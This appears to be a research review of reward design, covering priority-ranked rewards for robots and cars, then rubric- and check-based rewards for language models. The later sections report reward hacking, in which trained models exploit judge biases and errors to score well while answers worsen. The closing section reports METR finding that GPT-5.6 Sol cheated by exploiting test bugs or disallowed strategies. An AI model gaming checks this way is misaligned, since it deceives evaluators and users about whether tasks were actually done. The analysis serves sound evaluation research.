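Qian and colleagues posted the extended paper in February 2026, and the conference version was due in May. No independent replication or published criticism seems to have appeared, so the evidence comes from one team, one language model, three simulated tasks and five orders. The researchers call tests on real robots an important next step.

The L2HR code is public, so other researchers could add the missing comparison group with fairly little work: flat rewards that also take the previous and current options as input. A fair test would treat the orders the same way in every prompt, either combined or separate.

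## Rewards that rank requirements by priority

Dividing a reward by subtask lets a designer control when each requirement applies, but not which one matters more when two conflict. For example, a car that has to brake hard to avoid a crash can't also keep the ride comfortable. Designers use priority-ranked rewards to settle such conflicts in advance.

### How a weighted sum trades safety for comfort

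Suppose a reward gives 100 points for a trip without a crash and 1 point for every comfortable second:

- safe trip, 20 comfortable seconds: 100 + 20 = 120
- trip that ends in a crash, 130 comfortable seconds: 0 + 130 = 130

The trip with the crash scores higher. A ranking instead compares trips on safety first, and on comfort only when they are equally safe, so no amount of comfort can make up for a crash.

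Raising the safety reward to 1,000 points would put these two trips in the right order, but the agent would still take a small risk of a crash for enough extra comfort, as it would with a larger crash penalty.

Many designers still rely on weights rather than rankings. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up terms for progress, traffic rules, speed and collisions, with a collision penalty that its designers hope is large enough to dominate the rest. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) averages the scores of all traffic rules that apply to a scene, without ranking them, and leaves comfort out of the reward.

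### Potential-based shaping

One way to build a ranking into a reward uses potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. As in the EPIC example, a potential Φ scores how promising each state is, and the agent receives an extra reward at every step:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy stays the same because the extra rewards cancel over an episode. Each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and after T steps only the two ends remain:

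total extra reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The other term shrinks to zero in an endless task with γ below 1, but in a task that ends, the designer has to make it zero by setting the potential of all final states to zero. The shaping then changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking.

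### HPRS: a potential built from ranked requirements

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, use this technique to turn a ranked list of requirements into a reward. HPRS stands for hierarchical potential-based reward shaping. The designer writes each requirement as a condition on the state, with a keyword that sets its rank. "Ensure" marks a safety requirement, "achieve" or "conquer" marks the target, and "encourage" marks a comfort requirement. Software then does the rest:

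1. It scores every requirement from 0 to 1. A safety requirement scores 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The other scores fall gradually from 1 to 0 as the violation grows.
2. It multiplies each score by the scores of all requirements ranked above it.
3. It adds up the products to get the potential Ψ.
4. It adds the change in potential, Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), to a base reward of 1 point for reaching the target.

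Take a car halfway round a lap, with a safety score of 1, a target score of 0.5 and one comfort requirement with a score of 0.8:

Ψ = 1 + (1 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.9

If the car hits the wall, its safety score drops to 0. Every term in the potential has that score as a factor, so the whole potential drops to 0, however comfortable the ride is.

Safety always takes priority, but the comfort requirements together can outweigh progress toward the target. In the driving task, each of the five comfort requirements adds its own term. A car that has covered 40% of the lap and meets all five therefore has a potential of 1 + 0.4 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.4, compared with 1.5 for a car that has covered 50% and meets none.

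### HPRS against hand-designed and logic-based rewards

Berducci and colleagues tested HPRS on eight simulated tasks, with ten trained agents per reward and 50 test episodes per agent. They compared it with three kinds of reward:

- The hand-designed reward is the one that came with each environment.
- The logic-based rewards, TLTL and BHNR, use the robustness of a temporal-logic formula. TLTL computes it once for the whole episode, and BHNR computes it over a moving window of steps.
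- The weighted sums add up the requirements separately, either with equal weights or with weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort.

The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent reached the target without breaking a safety requirement.

| Task | Hand-designed | TLTL | Weighted sum (1, 0.5, 0.25) | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with obstacle | 78% | 0% | 78% | 87% |
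| Lunar Lander with obstacle | 72% | 0% | 91% | 91% |
| Two-legged walker | 99% | 45% | 43% | 96% |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | 29% | 0% | 3% | 85% |
| Driving alone | 74% | 32% | 75% | 73% |
| Following another car | 97% | 12% | 81% | 99% |
| Four-legged robot | 96% | 0% | 7% | 90% |
| Humanoid | 99% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

BHNR did even worse than TLTL overall, with 49% on Lunar Lander and 0% on every other task. Both logic-based rewards combine all requirements into one formula, so a single badly violated requirement can hide progress on the others.

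HPRS was the most consistent method, but ranking wasn't always necessary. The weighted sum did equally well on Lunar Lander and slightly better at driving alone. In that driving task, its agents were safe in 96% of episodes, compared with 97% for HPRS. The large differences were in the walking tasks.

The team says that HPRS came within 5% of the best reward on every task. That claim is based on a different score, which weights completed episodes by comfort. On the humanoid task, HPRS scores 0.28 on this measure and the hand-designed reward scores 0.23. But both rewards kept the humanoid safe in 99% of episodes, and the hand-designed one completed the task far more often. If the target ranks above comfort, the hand-designed reward did better on this task.

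The designers of the benchmark rewards may not have been aiming for these comfort requirements. But Berducci and colleagues tuned one of their two learning algorithms on the original, hand-designed rewards, which should have helped those rewards in the comparison.

When driving alone, HPRS agents trained with the comfort requirements steered comfortably in 27% of steps, compared with 8% for agents trained without them, and changed their controls smoothly in 70%, compared with 32%. The agents trained with these requirements also stayed below the maximum speed in 99% of steps, up from 36%, but stayed above the minimum speed in only 48%, down from 89%. HPRS ranks classes of requirements but has no rule for conflicts within a class.

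Smooth control matters outside the simulator because real motors can't follow commands that jump between extremes. The team trained driving agents in simulation, randomly varying the sensor noise and the car's response to commands, and then ran them on one-tenth-scale race cars. One car completed a lap of a narrow 21-metre track, and another followed a leading car at a comfortable distance. The team published no success rates for these demonstrations.

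### How shaping improved comfort

Berducci and colleagues prove that HPRS leaves the best policy for the base reward unchanged. The base reward counts only the target, so it isn't obvious why their agents drove more comfortably. With γ = 1, every policy that always finishes the lap earns the same point, however uncomfortable the drive. Shaping might affect which of these policies an agent happens to learn, but it would give the agent no reason to prefer a comfortable one.

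The likely explanation is that the proof assumes γ = 1, while the published settings for six of the eight tasks, including both driving tasks, use γ = 0.99. The team's shaping term, Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), also leaves out γ. The potentials in the middle of the episode therefore don't cancel completely:

total extra reward = −Ψ(s₀) + 0.01 × [Ψ(s₁) + 0.99Ψ(s₂) + 0.99²Ψ(s₃) + …] + 0.99ᵀ⁻¹Ψ(s_T)

The sum in brackets runs up to the second-to-last state. In effect, the agent earns 1% of the current potential, which includes comfort, at every step. If comfort raises the potential by 0.4 throughout a 100-step lap, it adds about 0.25 points before the last step. The point for finishing is worth about 0.37 after discounting, so comfort has a real influence on what the agent learns. The formula also doesn't set the potential of final states to zero, which gives the agent another reason to end an episode safely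 and comfortably.

HPRS would not put safety first without these departures from the theorem. The base reward doesn't penalise a crash, which only ends the episode. In the driving task, agents trained on the hand-designed reward finished 74% of laps and broke the safety requirement in the other 26%, while HPRS agents finished 73% and broke it in only 3%. The base reward scores the first group higher, so shaping that preserved its best policy would favour finishing over safety.

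A follow-up paper, *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022), takes safety out of the reward. The agent maximises its return subject to a limit on the expected number of violations. Each violation ends the episode, so the limit is roughly a maximum probability of failure. The designer still has to choose the limit, but "at most one failure in a hundred episodes" is easier to judge than a weight of 1,000.

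### HERON: a ranking that labels comparisons

HPRS needs a formula for every requirement and a potential that combines them. The HERON method uses the ranking only to decide which of two recorded runs is better (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, 2023; published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025).

A person first ranks the available signals, such as queue length and waiting time for a set of traffic lights. HERON then works as follows:

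1. It compares two runs on the most important signal. If they differ by more than a margin, the better run is preferred.
2. If they don't, it treats them as tied and compares them on the next signal.
3. If they tie on every signal, it discards the pair.
4. It trains a reward model on the resulting preferences, using the same statistical model as EARS, and trains an agent on that reward.

The margin is one standard deviation of the signal across the recorded runs. Without it, a tiny difference in queue length would determine almost every comparison, and the lower-priority signals would rarely affect the result.

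The margin can also produce preferences that no reward can match. Take three runs and margins of 5 cars and 10 seconds:

| Run | Queue | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cars | 60 seconds |
| B | 14 cars | 45 seconds |
| C | 18 cars | 30 seconds |

Runs A and B count as tied on queue length, so B is better because its wait is shorter. C is better than B for the same reason. But A is better than C because its queue is 8 cars shorter, too large a difference to count as a tie. These comparisons form a cycle, so a reward model that gives each run one number must get at least one of them wrong.

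In the traffic experiment, agents controlled four junctions. Bukharin and colleagues compared HERON with weighted sums whose weights shrank at a constant rate down the ranking, and tried ten rates. HERON agents performed significantly better, even compared with agents trained directly on the ground-truth reward used for scoring. Changing the second-ranked signal also changed the agents' behaviour in the expected direction, which is the most direct evidence that they followed the ranking.

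Results elsewhere were mixed:

| Test | Measure | Best hand-designed reward | HERON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs, 1 attempt | Problems solved | 1.71% | 1.72% |
| Writing programs, 50 attempts | Problems solved | 9.81% | 10.19% |
| Following written instructions | Average win rate against the starting model | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| Four-legged robot | Ground-truth score | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| One-legged robot | Ground-truth score | 0.72 | 0.78 |
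| Running robot | Ground-truth score | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The instruction-following result is hard to interpret because HERON used a different training algorithm from the methods it was compared with. In the programming test, the team also multiplied the learned reward by a factor they set by hand and tuned. The ground-truth scores for the traffic lights and robots are weighted sums, so they measure whether agents learn well from ranked preferences, not whether they respect the ranking.

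HERON's clearest practical advantage is that it needs less tuning. In the traffic task, an automatic search for good weights could also produce strong agents, but it took 5 to 15 times as many tuning attempts. However, training with HERON took about 25% longer on average than training on a weighted sum.

### Tiered Reward: a guarantee about goals and obstacles

A designer may want more assurance than experiments can give. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, whose team includes Michael Littman, prove a guarantee for tasks in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid obstacles. They divide the states into three tiers (obstacles, background and goals) and give every state in a tier the same reward. An episode effectively ends at an obstacle or a goal. The rewards must satisfy

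r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle quantity is the return for staying in background states forever. With γ = 0.9 and a background reward of −0.1, it is −1, so an obstacle must be worth less than −1 and a goal more than −1.

The theorem states that the best policy under such a reward is Pareto-optimal. This means that no other policy is, at every point in time, at least as likely to have reached the goal and at most as likely to have hit an obstacle, with a strict improvement somewhere. Under the inequality, reaching the goal earlier always raises the return, and so does hitting an obstacle later. A policy that improved on the best one in this way would therefore have a higher return, which is impossible.

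Rewards that only put the tiers in the right order often fail this test. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 rewards for a small grid with a goal and a lava square, all with lava below background and background below goal. For 90.5% of them, the policy that earned the most reward was worse than some other policy by the theorem's standard. One example gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for background and 0 for the goal. With γ = 0.9, wandering forever gives a return of −9, so the agent has little reason to avoid ending the episode quickly in the lava. The same error gave the driving agent that lost a point per second a reason to crash.

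The guarantee doesn't put safety first, though. Zhou and colleagues ask whether one policy's 5% higher chance of reaching the goal is worth its 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle. Neither policy is better in both respects, so the theorem allows either, and the choice depends on the exact rewards.

With more than three tiers, such as one for each subgoal, the rewards must grow from each tier to the next one down by a factor of at least 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Agents learned faster with Tiered Reward than with a simple penalty per step, and more tiers usually helped. But in a task with four connected rooms, more than five tiers slowed learning. After the team scaled all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, the rewards of the best tiers were so close that the learning algorithm could barely distinguish them.

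Zhou and colleagues also tried using the tiers as a potential for reward shaping. The potentials are negative, so an agent that stays in one tier receives a small positive reward at each step (0.1 when Φ = −10 and γ = 0.99). This shaping doesn't change the best policy, but the agent explored less and learned much more slowly in one of the grids.

### Ranked objectives in driving

Most of these methods still combine the requirements into a single number per step, so a large enough gain on one can offset a loss on another. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) keep the objectives separate in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Their agent ranks safety first, then risk (keeping a distance from hazards), lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each possible action, it estimates a range of future returns on each objective. It discards actions that are clearly worse for safety, compares the remaining ones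 on risk, and continues down the list. Two actions count as equal on an objective if they differ by less than a set tolerance.

Comparisons between ranked requirements need to cover future returns, because a car can break a rule long after the mistake that caused it. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a planner with ranked traffic rules and gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck. The car obeys every rule until it reaches a no-overtaking sign, by which point it has no room to move back into its lane.

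Abouelazm and colleagues trained agents to cross junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator and tested them on new layouts. The baselines used the same five objectives in a weighted sum, with weights based on the ranking. These are the results in the densest traffic:

| Agent | Crossed successfully | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 43% | 54% |
| Weighted sum, several networks | 50% | 49% |
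| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 46% | 51% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 64% | 35% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2, risk and lane keeping unranked against each other | 64% | 34% |

Ranking helped considerably with the smaller tolerance but did no better than a weighted sum with the larger one. The order of the middle objectives made almost no difference, so a designer may not need to decide which of them matters more. The results come from only three training runs per method, and success rates under the weighted sums had standard deviations of 16 to 18 percentage points. Even the best agents collided in about a third of their attempts, because an agent that puts safety first can still lack the skill to cross a busy junction.

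### When a strict ranking is wrong

Few people want safety to always come first. A parked car is safer than a moving one, so a car that ranks safety strictly first should stay parked. Abouelazm and colleagues say they use a tolerance because, under strict ranking, an agent may give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance and end up standing still. Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues audited had the opposite fault of ranking a crash above staying parked.

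The kitchen robot could have a similar problem. If someone moved the stool right beside the eggs, a robot that ranked staying 1.5 metres from the stool above its task would leave the eggs on the table. The ranking doesn't show whether the person would have preferred one careful step inside that distance. They might not if the stool is there to keep the robot away from a sleeping cat.

A tolerance allows small sacrifices, but they can add up. If an agent treats a 0.1% risk of a crash as a tie with no risk and picks the more comfortable action each time, it has about a 63% chance of crashing within 1,000 such decisions. Choosing a tolerance is also much like choosing a weight, because both determine how much safety the agent may give up for something else.

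The right order can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark with ranked rules, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may drive against traffic because progress temporarily matters more than the road rules. At a busy junction, hesitation confuses other drivers, so rules about making intentions clear should rank higher. A designer can write a separate ranking for each kind of scene, but the agent must then recognise the scene correctly to apply the right one.

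## Language models trained on written criteria or coded checks

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The prompt is the state, the response is a long series of actions that each add a word or part of a word, and the reward usually comes only when the response is complete. The prompt also contains the specification. If a user writes "recommend five to eight hikes, shortest first", the recommendations are the task and the order is a behaviour specification.

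The hand-designed reward here is a coded check, a program that runs unit tests on generated code, compares a mathematical answer with the correct one, or tests a format rule such as a maximum number of words. The language-derived reward comes from a list of written criteria, called a rubric or checklist, which another language model applies to every response. In the robot tasks, by contrast, a language model wrote the reward code once, before training. Many developers instead use a learned preference model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer.

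### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn criteria into a reward as follows:

1. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, with a reference answer as a guide. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 responses to the prompt.
3. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0).
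4. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

5. The learning algorithm, GRPO, makes responses that earned more than the average of the 16 more likely, and the others less likely.

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A coded check is the special case in which a program, rather than a judge, marks a single criterion.

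For example, He, Li and colleagues (2025) include a request for hikes in the Ozarks in *AdvancedIF*, their work on testing and training models to follow instructions. Here are four of its criteria, with labels added for illustration:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends 5 to 8 hikes (essential) | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Orders them from shortest to longest (important) | 0.7 | not met | met |
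| Gives the time for each hike (important) | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Writes times as hours and minutes (optional) | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Reward | | 1.0/2.7 = 0.37 | 1.7/2.7 = 0.63 |

Response B gets a higher reward even though it fails the only essential criterion, just as a comfortable ride could offset a crash in a weighted sum of driving rewards.

### The share of criteria met and the share of perfect responses

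An evaluator can report the share of criteria met or the share of responses that meet all of them. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls these the constraint satisfaction rate and the all-or-nothing metric. They can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose each model writes four responses, each with four criteria:

| | Criteria met in each response | Share of criteria met | Share of responses that meet all four |
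|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4, 3, 3, 3 | 13/16 = 81% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Model 2 | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 10/16 = 63% | 2/4 = 50% |

Users who edit every response would probably prefer Model 1, since most of its responses need only one correction, but those who can use only perfect responses would prefer Model 2.

The gap between the two measures usually grows with the number of criteria. If a model meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them 66% of the time when there are four and 35% when there are ten. Real failures are not independent. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the single-turn prompts in AdvancedIF, which have 7.4 criteria on average. The model met 56.8% of the criteria, and 18.1% of its responses met every criterion in their prompt.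 Independent failures would have given only about 1.5%, so failures must be concentrated in some responses.

The same choice arises in training. He and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on two rewards, one for the share of criteria met and one that paid only for a perfect response. The table gives the percentage of test responses that met every criterion:

| Reward | Single-turn requests | Long conversations | Standing instructions from a developer | Average |
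|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |

The all-or-nothing reward did best on average, as expected, since the test used the same rule. The share-based reward produced the best result on long conversations but made single-turn results worse than no training. These uneven results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them, and the published table gives no error ranges. The table also lists an average of 55.7 for a mixture of the two rewards, but the three scores behind it average 52.8.

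An all-or-nothing reward can also be too sparse to learn from. If 2% of a model's responses meet every criterion, about 72% of groups of 16 contain no perfect response. All 16 responses then earn zero, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

Some researchers look for a compromise. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, so Response B would get no reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related criteria and awards a group's weight only if the response meets all of them. Suppose a group has three criteria, and a model meets each of the first two 90% of the time, independently. Meeting the third then earns the group's weight 81% of the time. If the model meets each of the first two only 10% of the time, meeting the third earns the weight 1% of the time. The model therefore gains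 little from meeting easy criteria in groups it otherwise fails.

### Criteria compared with overall scores

Gunjal and colleagues compared written criteria with a judge's overall score from 1 to 10, rather than with a coded check or a learned preference model. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 health prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by doctors.

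| What the judge had when it gave the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response only | 23.9% |
| The response and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria that people wrote | 34.8% |

Both the criteria and the reference answers helped. The fairest comparison is between 31.7% and 35.9%, because both rewards used the same reference answers.

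For these results, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall score. This did better in the team's experiments than the weighted share, which adds up fixed weights. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference.

HealthBench also favoured models trained on criteria, because it scores responses against criteria and the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged responses in both training and testing. Some of the benefit carried over to GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where these models had a relative improvement of up to 7% over models trained on a plain overall score.

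### Checklists compared with learned preference models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used learned preference models as a baseline. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations and had a large model write a checklist for each, based on how sample responses fell short. A judge model scored each item 25 times from 0 to 100, and they averaged the scores. Where a program could test an item exactly, they averaged the program's result with the judge's.

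They generated two responses per instruction, kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on some item, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour the response with the higher total, rather than training directly on the scores. To choose the better response, the baselines instead used two leading preference models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the same judge without a checklist.

| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge, no checklist | Checklist |
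|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: prompts with every coded check passed (strict) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| FollowBench: share of criteria met | 82.6 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| FollowBench: responses that meet all | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench: share of criteria met | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard: win rate | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
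| AlpacaEval: win rate, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

Checklists did best on the first four rows, which measure whether responses follow stated requirements. Skywork did best on the last two, which use a judge to compare whole answers to everyday requests. The title's claim therefore holds for following explicit instructions but not for general preference. Even for instruction following, checklists mainly avoided the losses that the other methods caused on strict IFEval.

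The preference models were more accurate than checklists at predicting which response people had marked as better. Skywork was right on 89.9% of difficult chat pairs, and checklists were right on 80.7%. As with the Lunar Lander rewards, closer agreement with human judgements did not always lead to better training.

The checklist reward was also partly hand-designed, because it included coded checks. Removing these checks lowered the share of FollowBench responses that met every criterion from 75.3% to 73.8%, and using only the coded checks lowered it to 73.6%.

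### Training on coded checks

Yoon and colleagues trained five versions of small language models with a reward based only on coded checks. They used about 95,000 prompts with one to five checkable constraints each, and the reward was the share of checks passed. To evaluate the models, they counted the test prompts on which the response passed every check, and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request.

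| Average over five models | Every check passed | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Coded checks only | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| Coded checks with a likelihood bonus | 34.64% | 4.59 |

Training on checks alone made the models follow the constraints more often but answer the request less well, the opposite of the kitchen robot's failure. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had passed the checks before training.

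The bonus in the last row comes from CALIF, Yoon and colleagues' own method. It rewards a response if the original model, given the request without the constraints, assigns it about the same likelihood as its own earlier answers. The bonus preserved quality but lost more than half of the improvement in checks passed. Rewarding likelihood without an upper limit failed because the model learned to write long, repetitive text.

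The effect of coded checks on other written criteria depended on the measure. For Tülu 3 8B, another of the five models, the share of AdvancedIF criteria met fell from 70.4% to 65.6%, but the share of responses that met every criterion went from 27.7% to 28.4%, which is within the variation between runs.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares rubric scores with a baseline of unit tests, a coded check for generated programs. On two of four programming benchmarks, training with a single rubric score for the whole answer did no better than training on unit tests. Scoring each step separately did better than unit tests on three of the four. Written criteria may therefore add little to a good test unless they identify which part of an answer went wrong.

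Coded checks and written criteria can also work together. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares scoring methods on 100 prompts with 16 responses each, without training a model. When rubric scoring included coded checks, the top-ranked response passed exactly in 69.5% of cases, compared with 48.0% for the same scoring without them. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports a training experiment in which combining coded checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

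### Satisfying the judge without satisfying the user

A model trained on written criteria can earn a high reward for a poor response if the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet, or if the criteria leave out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They compared the trained models with the untrained one, but had no coded check or learned preference model as a baseline.

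When a judge marked a criterion as newly met, the judgment counted as a mistake if all members of a panel of three stronger models disagreed. In medicine, the share of these judgments that were mistakes rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. In science, the share ranged from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and from 19% to 28% with the strong one.

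Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria. As with the kitchen reward that ranked every recorded run correctly, agreement before training is poor evidence of how reliable the judge will be later. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, so some of the improvement they measured may not be real. Criteria that combined several requirements accounted for 36% of the mistakes, which is a good reason to put only one requirement in each.

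The second problem remained even with the strong judge. Three evaluator models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they saw the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the criteria caused this by mostly rewarding what a response contains. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while those about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. However, the evidence is a correlation, the evaluators were language models rather than patients or doctors, and the team ran training only once in each setting.

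Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, and also recorded its score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the training reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The split began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so a short trial run could miss it.

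The baseline model was trained the same way, but without the bias added to the judge. On an instruction-following benchmark with coded checks, it scored 33.3 and the untrained model scored 31.7. The models that learned to exploit the judge's bias scored lower than both, between 23.7 and 27.3.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes tracking the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. If one judge always scores higher by the same amount, the gap stays constant, so a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to get high scores from the training judge in particular.

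*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), by contrast, argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two positions may be compatible, since random mistakes tend to average out over many responses, but the model can learn a consistent bias. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports training on about 900 prompts with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria each. An informal reading of a sample of responses found no systematic loss of quality after training, though the baseline was again the untrained model.

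### One set of runs, three results

An evaluator who uses a coded check has to decide how to treat a model that passes it by forbidden means. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

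| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, solving 40 properly, cheating on 20 and failing 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (40 of 80) if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon would be shorter than the length of these tasks in the first case, equal to their length in the second and longer in the third. If success falls only slowly as tasks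 get longer, the three horizons can be far apart.

Cheating should count as failure when measuring adherence, because the model did not do the task as instructed. How to score it when measuring ability is less clear, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Discarding the attempts may not be neutral, since doing so left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

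METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour figure partly depends on how clearly the tasks stated what was forbidden. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.
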